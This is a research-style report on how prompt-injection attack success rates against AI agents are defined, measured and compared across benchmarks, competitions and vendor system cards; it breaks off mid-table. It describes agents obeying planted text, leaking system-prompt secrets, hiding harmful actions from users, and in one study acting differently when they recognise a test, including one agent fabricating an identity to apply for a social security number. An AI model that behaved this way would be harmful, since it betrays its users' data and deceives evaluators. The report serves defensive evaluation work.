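In many older tests, the hostile text tries to make the agent do something unrelated to its task. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues instead wrote 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with the task itself, so the agent can be fooled while doing the job it was given. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user specifies that the order record determines the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives false grounds for refunding $1,074.99.

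One definition of an injection is text meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. If an analyst asks only what reason a supplier gave for a delay, a lie from the supplier is misinformation rather than an injection, because the supplier is the proper source for its own reasons. The definition also covers attacks that contain no command, such as false claims about the facts of a case. One defence that detects and removes hostile text reduced the success rate of direct requests from 15.0% to 2.4%, but reduced that of false claims only from 18.6% to 12.1%, so a test that included only direct requests would have overstated the defence's effectiveness.

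### Two formal definitions

Evertz and colleagues wanted a definition of confidentiality that did not depend on anyone's judgement of what is sensitive. They represent a run as a transcript:

τ = (system prompt, user request, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Each aᵢ is either a message from the agent or a tool call with its result. The environment contains a secret string, *s*. A leak occurs if *s* appears, character for character, in some aᵢ that the attacker can observe. Without the condition about the attacker, an agent would count as leaking the secret just by opening the file that contains it, because the transcript includes tool results.

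One study tested ten agents with access to email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. The researchers varied which tools held the hostile text, the secret or both, which gave 20 combinations. They made 100 attempts on each agent per combination, spread over 14 types of attack, and the system prompt always told the agent to keep the secret. They excluded the roughly 10% of attempts in which a tool call failed, so the leak rates cover only attempts in which the tools worked. Every agent leaked the secret under at least one type of attack.

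Evertz and colleagues ran two simpler tests to find out where the weakness lay. When the secret was in the system prompt and the model had no tools, attacks extracted it from Llama 3.1 8B in 14.6% of attempts and from the 70B version in 22.4%. When the secret was in a single tool the model could use, the rates were 20.3% and 63.0%. The researchers conclude that tools make leakage worse. The results support this for the larger model, but the second test also moved the secret, so tool access may not be the only cause. All the models tested are old and have at most 72 billion parameters.

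Their control for accidental leakage was weak. They asked the models without tools harmless questions, such as whether they liked pineapple on pizza, and the models never revealed the secret. That rules out random disclosure, but it doesn't show what a model would do with an ordinary task that involved the secret, such as summarising the folder that contains it.

Alpay and Alpay's definition adapts noninterference, an idea from computer security in which changes to a protected input must not affect what an observer sees. Their version asks whether untrusted text can make a forbidden outcome more or less likely when everything legitimate stays the same. Let *O* be any text that a realistic attacker could supply, and *O₀* a harmless version. *L* gives the information that the agent is allowed to use from each, and *P* is the probability of the forbidden outcome. An agent meets the definition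 if, for a small number ε:

−ε ≤ P(O) − P(O₀) ≤ ε, whenever L(O) = L(O₀)

For the purchasing agent, *O* is the supplier's offer with the hidden request, and *O₀* is the same offer without it. Both contain the same delivery terms, which the agent may use. The forbidden outcome is an email that gives the supplier the price ceiling. If the agent sends such an email in 12% of runs with the hidden request and 2% of runs without it, the attacker's "advantage", Alpay and Alpay's term for the difference, is 10 percentage points.

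AgentSecBench applies the definition in three games, each with a harmless control for every attack:

| Game | What the agent reads | Forbidden outcome | What the control leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | A document to summarise, with a planted request for a marker | The marker appears in the answer | The planted request |
| Retrieval confidentiality | A permitted customer's record, another customer's record with a canary, and a request to reveal it | The canary appears in the answer | The other customer's record and the request |
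| Capability integrity | A tool result that calls for a forbidden action | The agent selects the action | The call for that action |

The test had 576 runs, covering eight pairs per game, two models and six conditions (no defence and five defences). Without a defence, the attack never succeeded in the instruction game, but it succeeded in 3 of 16 retrieval runs and 15 of 16 capability runs. The average of 37.5% is not close to the rate in any one game. The two models, from the Qwen3 family, have only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence of how a commercial agent would behave.

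No forbidden outcome occurred in any control run. In the retrieval game, however, the control omits both the hostile request and the canary (the other customer's secret), so the model could fail only by inventing the canary. The test therefore can't distinguish an agent that obeyed the request from one that would have mentioned the secret anyway. A third version, with the secret but no hostile request, would separate injection from non-adversarial leakage.

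AgentSecBench also records whether the canary or forbidden action was still visible to the model after a defence processed the text. In the retrieval game, a filter that removed the other customer's secret reduced leaks to zero. Markers that labelled the text as untrusted left the secret visible, and the models leaked it in 9 of 16 runs, compared with 3 of 16 without the markers. A low leak rate can result from a filter keeping the secret from the model, or it can depend on how that particular model happened to behave when it saw the secret.

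### Realism and models that recognise a test

Simulated offices often behave differently from real ones. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, a simulated GitHub search tool did not accept GitHub's normal search syntax, but agents kept using that syntax. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for technical reasons. Agents may also infer from odd tools that the office is fake.

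In the English runs of 156 tasks per model, one model appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation at least twice, and the other at least five times. In one of these cases, the agent created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising that such simulations should be used responsibly. Believing the situation was unreal may have made it more willing to do harm.

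Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 agent runs for cases where a model mentioned being tested. Most matches were false alarms, such as a reference to an evaluator that was part of the task, but the clear cases usually occurred alongside a refusal or a safe result. Such a search can't detect awareness that a model never puts into words. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that benchmark scores may be too optimistic if models behave better when they recognise a test.

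None of these studies measures how much recognizing a test changes the success rate of injected instructions, so it is unclear whether published rates are too high or too low as a result. A method from the UK's AI Security Institute could help. For its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute collected records of models doing real work and asked models to tell them apart from test runs. It also separated clues in the task from clues in the simulated environment. A tester could make an artificial document store or email tool more realistic, but the task may still look like a test if nobody would normally give it to an agent.

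## What does an attack success rate tell us?

The same test runs can yield several correct attack success rates, depending on what is counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried indirect prompt injections on 13 models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), so a vendor and a critic could honestly quote different figures. The organisers later replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, and 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5.

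### Attempts and scenarios

An attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The published rates are based on attempts, not submissions. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of about 272,000 attempts but 12.8% of about 68,000 submissions.

The definition of success can matter just as much. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the concealment requirement, so its published rate is 8.5%. For a secret such as the purchasing office's price ceiling, 16% is the more relevant figure, because the supplier learns the ceiling even if the agent later tells the analyst about the email.

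Anthropic reports attack success rates per attempt and per scenario in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes its tests of the model. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. When the model used extended thinking (reasoning at length before it acts), 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000. These successes came from 13 of the 40 scenarios, so at least one attempt succeeded in 32.5% of scenarios.

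In another test, Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Of 2,800 attempts, 15 succeeded (0.54%), almost the same rate as in the coding test. But all 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the attack worked 7.5% of the time. An organisation might deal with that weakness by keeping the agent away from one kind of task. The coding result would be harder to work around, because a third of the tasks had some weakness.

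Neither the attempt rate nor the scenario-level rate is enough by itself. Adding many poor attempts lowers the attempt rate without making the agent safer, and the scenario-level rate tends to rise as the tester allows more attempts. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic repeated the coding test on Claude Mythos 5 with probes that check tool results for injected instructions, the attempt rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough that they may well be due to chance.

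### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The part in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k fail. Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to the Gray Swan competition, both for one attempt and for 15. For all three of these models, the formula predicts a higher rate than the benchmark found:

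| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding can't explain the gaps. Even if Opus 5's true rate for one attempt were 0.15%, the lowest figure that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would give 2.2%.

The error comes from averaging p across tasks before applying the formula, which overstates the k-attempt rate unless all the tasks are equally vulnerable. Suppose the supplier's hidden request could reach the purchasing agent during ten tasks. The agent always ignores it in nine of them and obeys it 31% of the time in the tenth. The average p is 3.1%, so the formula predicts that at least one of 15 attempts will succeed in 37.6% of tasks. In fact, at least one attempt almost always succeeds in the tenth task and none succeed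 in the others, so the true rate is about 10%. To calculate the true rate, a tester has to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results.

Successful attacks were also concentrated in a minority of scenarios in the tests with Shade. If the 0.56% attack success rate against Opus 5 had applied equally to every coding scenario, 200 attempts at each would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40, but Shade succeeded in 13. The same calculation for the computer-use test gives about 9 of 14 scenarios, but Shade succeeded in one.

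In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues modelled this spread in jailbreaking by letting the probability of success vary between harmful requests, following a Beta distribution. For large k, the share of requests that have failed on every attempt then falls roughly in proportion to k^−α, where α is small if many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. This is much slower than the exponential fall that a single p implies. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack method did worse than another against GPT-4.1-mini on a single attempt but better by 15 attempts, so a ranking based on one attempt may not hold for more attempts.

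Attempts may also not be independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a jailbreak test in which a hundred attempts were nearly identical, because the prompt never changed and the model's settings removed almost all randomness. Repeating such an attempt adds very little to the chance of success. If an attacker learns from failures, later attempts can be more likely to succeed, and the formula can understate the risk.

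In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used cooperating AI agents to attack Gemini 4 Argon, with Google's separate safeguards switched off. The agents only had to make the model call a harmless tool unrelated to its task. They succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts at each, and in another 21 within the next 170. If the odds in each scenario had stayed fixed, new successes should have become rarer, because the easiest scenarios tend to fall first. The results are consistent with the attackers learning as they went, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

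Success rates for different values of k are easy to confuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a jailbreaking study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one. The study generated 392 responses per request with its own method and picked the most promising, but generated only one with the older method. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Some testers instead require an attack to succeed repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that this can sharply lower the rate. Requiring repeated success is a sensible way to test reliability, but an attacker who wants to steal the price ceiling needs to succeed only once.

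### When no attack succeeds

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. When the model used extended thinking without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. No attacks succeeded with "auto mode", which adds the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

A result of 0 successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate above zero. If attacks would succeed in a share r of similar scenarios, the chance of seeing no success in 129 of them is (1 − r)^129, which falls to 5% when r is about 2.3%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be anything up to about 2.3%. (Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same answer.) Dividing by all 1,290 attempts instead would make the limit too low, at 0.23%, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

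The limit applies only to similar scenarios and similar attackers. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts at each. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3%. When they used Argon itself as the attacker, attacks succeeded in 13 of the same 100 scenarios. The 3% limit was calculated correctly, but only from attacks by the weaker attacker.

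At such low rates, scoring errors can also outnumber real successes. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as tα + f(1 − α), where α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If α is 0.2% and f is 1%, the measured rate will be about 1.2%, and most of that will be failed attacks counted as successes. The browser test used a program to check for success, which makes this kind of error less likely.

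### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Attack success rates can be much lower with a fixed set of attacks written in advance than with an adaptive attacker, who revises the attacks after seeing how the model or defence responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although the rates originally reported for most were near zero.

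Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO are defences that add or rearrange instructions in the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate models that try to flag hostile text. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker, and chose the ones they thought most likely to work against each defence. The first used the model's gradients to calculate changes that would help the attack. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded attacks that came closer to success. The third had a language model revise the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

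They tested eight of the defences on a subset of AgentDojo, the simulated office benchmark. The table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with the automated search, which could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. Every row uses Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last, where the defence is itself a trained model.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
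| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The other four defences did no better on different tests. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in 98% of its attacks on RPO and 100% of those on Circuit Breakers, two defences meant to stop jailbreaks. The same kind of attacker beat StruQ in every case. It also got past Data Sentinel every time and made the model do a different task with more than 80% accuracy, although Data Sentinel's original paper had reported that the defence missed almost no attacks.

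A fixed test can be misleading even when there is no defence. GPT-5 Mini with no defence had an attack success rate of 0% against the fixed attack and 75% against the search. With Spotlighting, the rate against the search was 47%, so the defence may have helped, at least for this model.

People did better than the search. On 29 combinations of model, task and defence that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

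Some of the same defences look much stronger when success is counted by submission. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, 11.1% of human submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. People still got past MELON, but it made success much rarer on that task. Spotlighting did not help in its own challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the success rate rose from 28.8% without it to 43.7% with it.

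Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore how much effort an attack takes, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence that can be broken with a day of ordinary computing provides no real security. This approach is standard in computer security, and it suits an organisation with a determined enemy. An organisation that mostly meets careless or opportunistic attackers may still benefit from a defence that triples the number of attempts an attacker needs, and the researchers accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks. They left out designs in which the agent makes its plan before reading any outside text, because the attack would be bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

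An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts than a fixed one, so a difference in their success rates can reflect both the adaptation and the extra attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with injections that a browser agent had encountered on real websites. Replayed unchanged, these succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the injection after each failure, the rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

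The attack success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49% to 65.23%. Sixty-four independent repetitions of the original attack could have raised it to 27% at most, so revising the attack must explain much of the increase. The rate against Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 2.05% to 30.66%. Repetition could in principle explain all of that increase, because 64 repetitions could have raised the rate to as much as 73%.

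The overall rates also combine attacks with different goals. Against GPT-5.5, 81% of attacks succeeded when the goal was only to change its answer, but 29% succeeded when the agent had to change something in its environment. A test of whether an agent will email a price ceiling is probably closer to the second kind.

### Do test attackers have an unfair advantage?

Anthropic describes its threat model as deliberately permissive. Its attackers practise on the test scenarios and get many attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent and are more likely to be detected with each further attempt. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the competition's success rates as an upper bound for attacks that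 must succeed in a single turn.

Extra knowledge helps an attacker somewhat. When Kurakin and colleagues let one attacker read the defending model's reasoning, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted fell from 100% to 92%. A supplier would not normally see that reasoning or the wording of the office's system prompt.

The objection is weaker for the number of attempts. Many agents run on models that anyone can use, so an attacker may be able to practise elsewhere, and the office would see only the finished attack. That attack might still fail, because the office's agent would differ from the one used for practice. The same attack doesn't always work twice even on the same model. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but not all.

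"Upper bound" is also too strong a term, since a better attacker may succeed more often. Not every adaptive test adapts to the model being tested. Shade, for example, was trained on earlier models before it attacked Opus 5 in the coding scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) urges caution about comparing Shade's results across models, partly because Shade was trained against Claude.

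*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that disagreements about how well a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model. It assumes an attacker who controls at least one source of untrusted text and knows the whole design, including the defence, but can't change the model's weights or the program that enforces the rules. An insider or a former contractor might come close to matching this attacker, but a stranger who plants text on a website would usually know much less.

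### From a test rate to a breach

An attack success rate measures how often an agent obeys hostile text that it reads in a particular test setting. Outside the test, as Zhang and colleagues note, an attacker can plant content but can't control whether or when an agent reads it. Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the agent always saw the attack, which makes sense for testing resistance but means the results don't reflect this uncertainty.

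An agent's expected number of breaches in a year is roughly the number of hostile documents it reads, multiplied by the fraction it obeys, the fraction of those cases in which it can reach both a secret and an outbound channel, and the fraction of the resulting transfers that monitoring fails to stop. Suppose the purchasing agent reads five hostile documents a year and obeys 2% of them. It can reach a secret and an outbound channel in half of those cases, and monitoring stops four out of five transfers. The expected number of breaches is then 5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, or about a 1% chance of a breach that year.

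These figures are invented, but they show how little we can infer about the risk of theft from the 2% attack success rate alone. If the office closed every outbound channel, the chance of theft would fall to zero, but the attack success rate would stay the same. If the agent read 500 hostile documents a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 63%.

An attacker who doesn't care which office to steal from also has many targets. Across 10,000 offices like the first one, the same figures give an average of 100 breaches a year. There could be hardly any breaches in most years and a great many in one, because a text that works on one agent may work on many others. For 28% of the tasks in tests by Chen and colleagues, attackers eventually succeeded against all seven models.

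Exposure is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. The same researchers took about 1.1 million different pages that filters had flagged as suspicious among those a browser agent read over a year. Three language models judged that 58,036 of them (5.3%) contained a real injection. The share among all web pages is presumably far lower, since the filters selected for suspicious pages. Most of these injections were also poor attacks on current models, with low success rates when their text was left unchanged. Those rates may be a fair guide for an agent that reads miscellaneous web pages, but a supplier with a contract at stake has good reason to put more effort into its attack.

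## How do current models compare?

The public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe is useful for comparing models because the 13 it tested faced mostly the same scenarios, and most faced a similar number of attackers. Gray Swan held the competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes, with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes, and published the results in March 2026. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 4.8% for Kimi K2, an open-weight model.

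### Three settings and a concealed attack

The competition had 41 scenarios in three settings. Four of the scenarios came from a trial round and are excluded from the published rates. In 18 scenarios, the agent called tools for work such as finance, health care or online shopping. In 15, it wrote and reviewed code, and in eight it operated a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.13% on computer-using agents and 2.51% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions, and they suggest that these scenarios were more similar to the models' safety training material.

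Weak points varied by model. For example, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of computer-use attempts but only 8.9% of tool-use attempts. It would still have ranked last without the computer-use scenarios, but by a much smaller margin.

Some scenarios required the attack to stay hidden as well as succeed. In one, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and a hostile marketing email tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether it gave any sign of the attack, and the attack succeeded only if the answer scored above 7 on each. The organisers measured concealment because users tend to read only the final answer.

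The concealment rule also affects the comparison between models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its answer met the criteria about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Opus 4.5. Together with the published rates, these figures imply that Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in about 2%. Gemini's published rate is 17 times that of Opus 4.5, but it took the harmful action only about eight times as often.

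Some of the companies whose models were tested also helped design the scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, but not Google, whose model did worst. I doubt this involvement explains much of the ranking, since one of Amazon's models also did badly when the organisers replayed the attacks. The participants also saw the models under random names, so they couldn't single out a company. However, a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successful attacks, so the rates partly reflect which models they chose to work on.

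### How attacks carried over between models

The organisers replayed successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. An attack's success rate on other models depended heavily on which model it had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had first worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had first worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, none worked on Opus 4.5 and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5.

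A group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a weakness in something the models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions. Because similar attacks can work on several models, an office gains little protection from keeping its choice of model secret.

The models also ranked differently in the replay. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't taken part in the competition, was 16%. For Opus 4.5 it was 2.5%, or about 67 successful attacks. The organisers didn't exclude the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 earlier, and at least half of those worked again, so they make up a third or more of the 67.

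### A benchmark built on the competition

Gray Swan has since held further rounds and turned the successful attacks into a benchmark that AI companies cite in their system cards. The first version, which Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5, has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on several models. The attackers' goals are all irreversible actions, such as stealing private data or transferring money. Anthropic used an enlarged version, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, gives results for 1,810 attacks from largely the same rounds.

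The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | First version (1,130 attacks) | Enlarged version (about 1,800 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
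| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra (8.5%) and Sol (27.0%) come from OpenAI's card, and the rest come from Anthropic's two cards. Comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 4.8% is reasonable because the two sets of attacks are almost the same size and come from the same source. However, Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on, and tested the Claude models with their standard classifiers but without Anthropic's protections against injection. If anything, this difference should have favoured Astra. Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash are too close to rank.

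Figures from different columns shouldn't be ranked together. Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two versions, from 2.0% to 4.8%. If its average on the original 28 scenarios had stayed the same, its average on the nine new ones would have been about 13.5%. Sol's rate rose by a smaller proportion, going from ten times Opus 5's rate to between five and six times.

According to Anthropic, models targeted in an attack competition also tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't, because participants tailor their attacks to the models in the competition. For this reason, the Opus 5 card warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others, and the Fable 5.1 card omits models that recent competitions had targeted. Most of the other companies' models in the Fable 5.1 card had results between 24% and 53%.

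Fable 5.1's average rate is low, but the rate varies with how the model is used, which would matter to the purchasing office. Over 15 attempts, it was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called tools. The analyst's agent is in the tool-calling group because it reads files and sends email through tools.

A result reported for one model can include responses from another. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, the system passes it to an older model. On this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 handled 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, including about half of those in coding. This made little difference to the result, because attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The effect was much larger in the coding test with the automated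 attacker Shade, where Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. In that test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The table ends in September, so it does not include Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 with a new system card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists prompt injection among the topics the card covers.

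### The order changes with the test

The three versions of GPT-5.6 rank differently in resistance to injected instructions depending on the test. Sol, the most capable version, was also the most resistant on Gray Swan's benchmark, followed by Terra and then Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the reverse order on OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, which used attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker.

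The models rank in a third order in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, which have no attacker. The agent works with email, messaging and sales software, where instructions are ambiguous, files resemble one another and permissions are complicated, but there is always a safe way to finish the task. OpenAI measured how often the agent sent data where it shouldn't have, first with the model alone and then with a confirmation policy, meaning instructions about when the agent must ask the user for approval.

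| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
| OpenAI's indirect injection test, success per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| OpenAI's workplace test, data exfiltration | 14.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| The same, with the confirmation policy | 8.8% | 4.6% | 8.5% |

Part of the disagreement may be noise, because the rates in OpenAI's injection test are close together and TechRepublic gives no margins of error. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, Luna's rate is more than twice Sol's, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

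Differences between the attacks may also explain some of this. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 before using GPT-Red to test it, while people wrote the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark. Perhaps all three versions learned to resist GPT-Red's usual methods, but only Sol learned something that also helped against unfamiliar ones. The published rates fit that explanation without confirming it. They also fit the simpler explanation that Luna ignores or refuses things more often in general. OpenAI raises a similar possibility about the jailbreak scores of Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna.

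Large differences between the models are more reliable than small ones. GPT-6 Astra did much better than Sol on both injection tests, and in the workplace test it sent data to the wrong place in 4.3% of cases, compared with 14.1% for Sol. With the confirmation policy, Astra's rate was 4.5%, almost the same as Terra's 4.6%, although the two were far apart in the injection results. An organisation worried mainly about ordinary mistakes could therefore learn little from the injection results.

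### Companies' own tests of newer models

In OpenAI's indirect injection test, Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, so 0.21% of attempts against Astra succeeded. OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra as to attack it, so Gray Swan's success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts is probably a better guide to how Astra handles attacks that people write.

OpenAI also tested "dots", agents based on Astra that run continuously and read new email without being asked. Their access is similar to that of the analyst's agent, since they work with the user's mail and other connected services. In the first test, each of 100 runs delivered 500 simulated emails, including 166 that GPT-Red had written to make the agent disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 hostile emails succeeded. In the second test, GPT-Red revised one email at a time after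 seeing how the agent had responded, and it failed in all 2,638 attempts.

Those zeros come from one family of attackers, and 100 runs without a success are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. Human testers found that the agents resisted hidden instructions and hostile attachments and generally didn't send data to outside addresses, but had weaknesses in how they handled sensitive disclosures and when they asked for approval. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested some of the cases. It says that it is still working on known vulnerabilities, and that exploiting them usually takes considerable preparation, plus either a very permissive request from the user or advanced methods. It gives no success rate for the human tests, so their results can't be compared with those of the automated tests.

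In Kurakin and colleagues' test of Gemini 4 Argon, part of Google's newest generation, the attacking agents eventually succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios. That is far above the rates for dots, but the attackers needed to trigger only a harmless tool call to succeed, and Google's separate safeguards were off. The two results therefore can't show whether Astra or Argon is more resistant.

### Secrets held in system prompts

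The tests so far cover a few dozen models, mostly from large companies. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested a much wider range of 363 models in November 2026, but they used direct injection, where the attacker is the user. They put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt, told the model never to reveal it, and tried to extract it through the chat. An AI agent wrote the messages with guidance from a human researcher, and an attempt counted as a success only if a response contained an exact copy of the code.

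The attacks obtained the code from 296 of the models, or 81.5%. They also obtained it from four models released after the list was fixed, for a total of 300. In 170 of these cases, the attack involved a language other than English, most often French. That may point to weaker training in other languages, though it may also reflect what the attacking agent happened to try.

The list came from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many providers. It includes cheap and specialised models that security tests rarely cover, among them several that people use mainly for role-play and storytelling. The eight-in-ten figure therefore applies to the whole catalogue and is not the failure rate of the leading models. It also counts any model that leaked at least once, however many attempts that took. TechRepublic reports that only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6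 Sol succeeded, but a model with a rate that low would still be counted among the 296 after one successful attack.

The other 67 models haven't been shown to be safe, because Serpa and colleagues discarded 17 of them and list the other 50 as pending. They also caution that a random code has no obvious value, so a model that reveals one might or might not protect a customer's medical details. Either way, they advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts and enforce important rules with ordinary software outside the model. An office that wrote its price ceiling into the agent's standing instructions would be relying on the model alone to keep it secret.

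### What the companies disclose

Most of these results reach the public through the companies that make the models, even when someone else ran the test:

| Result | Who ran the test | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models, enlarged Gray Swan benchmark | Gray Swan | Standard classifiers on, injection protections off |
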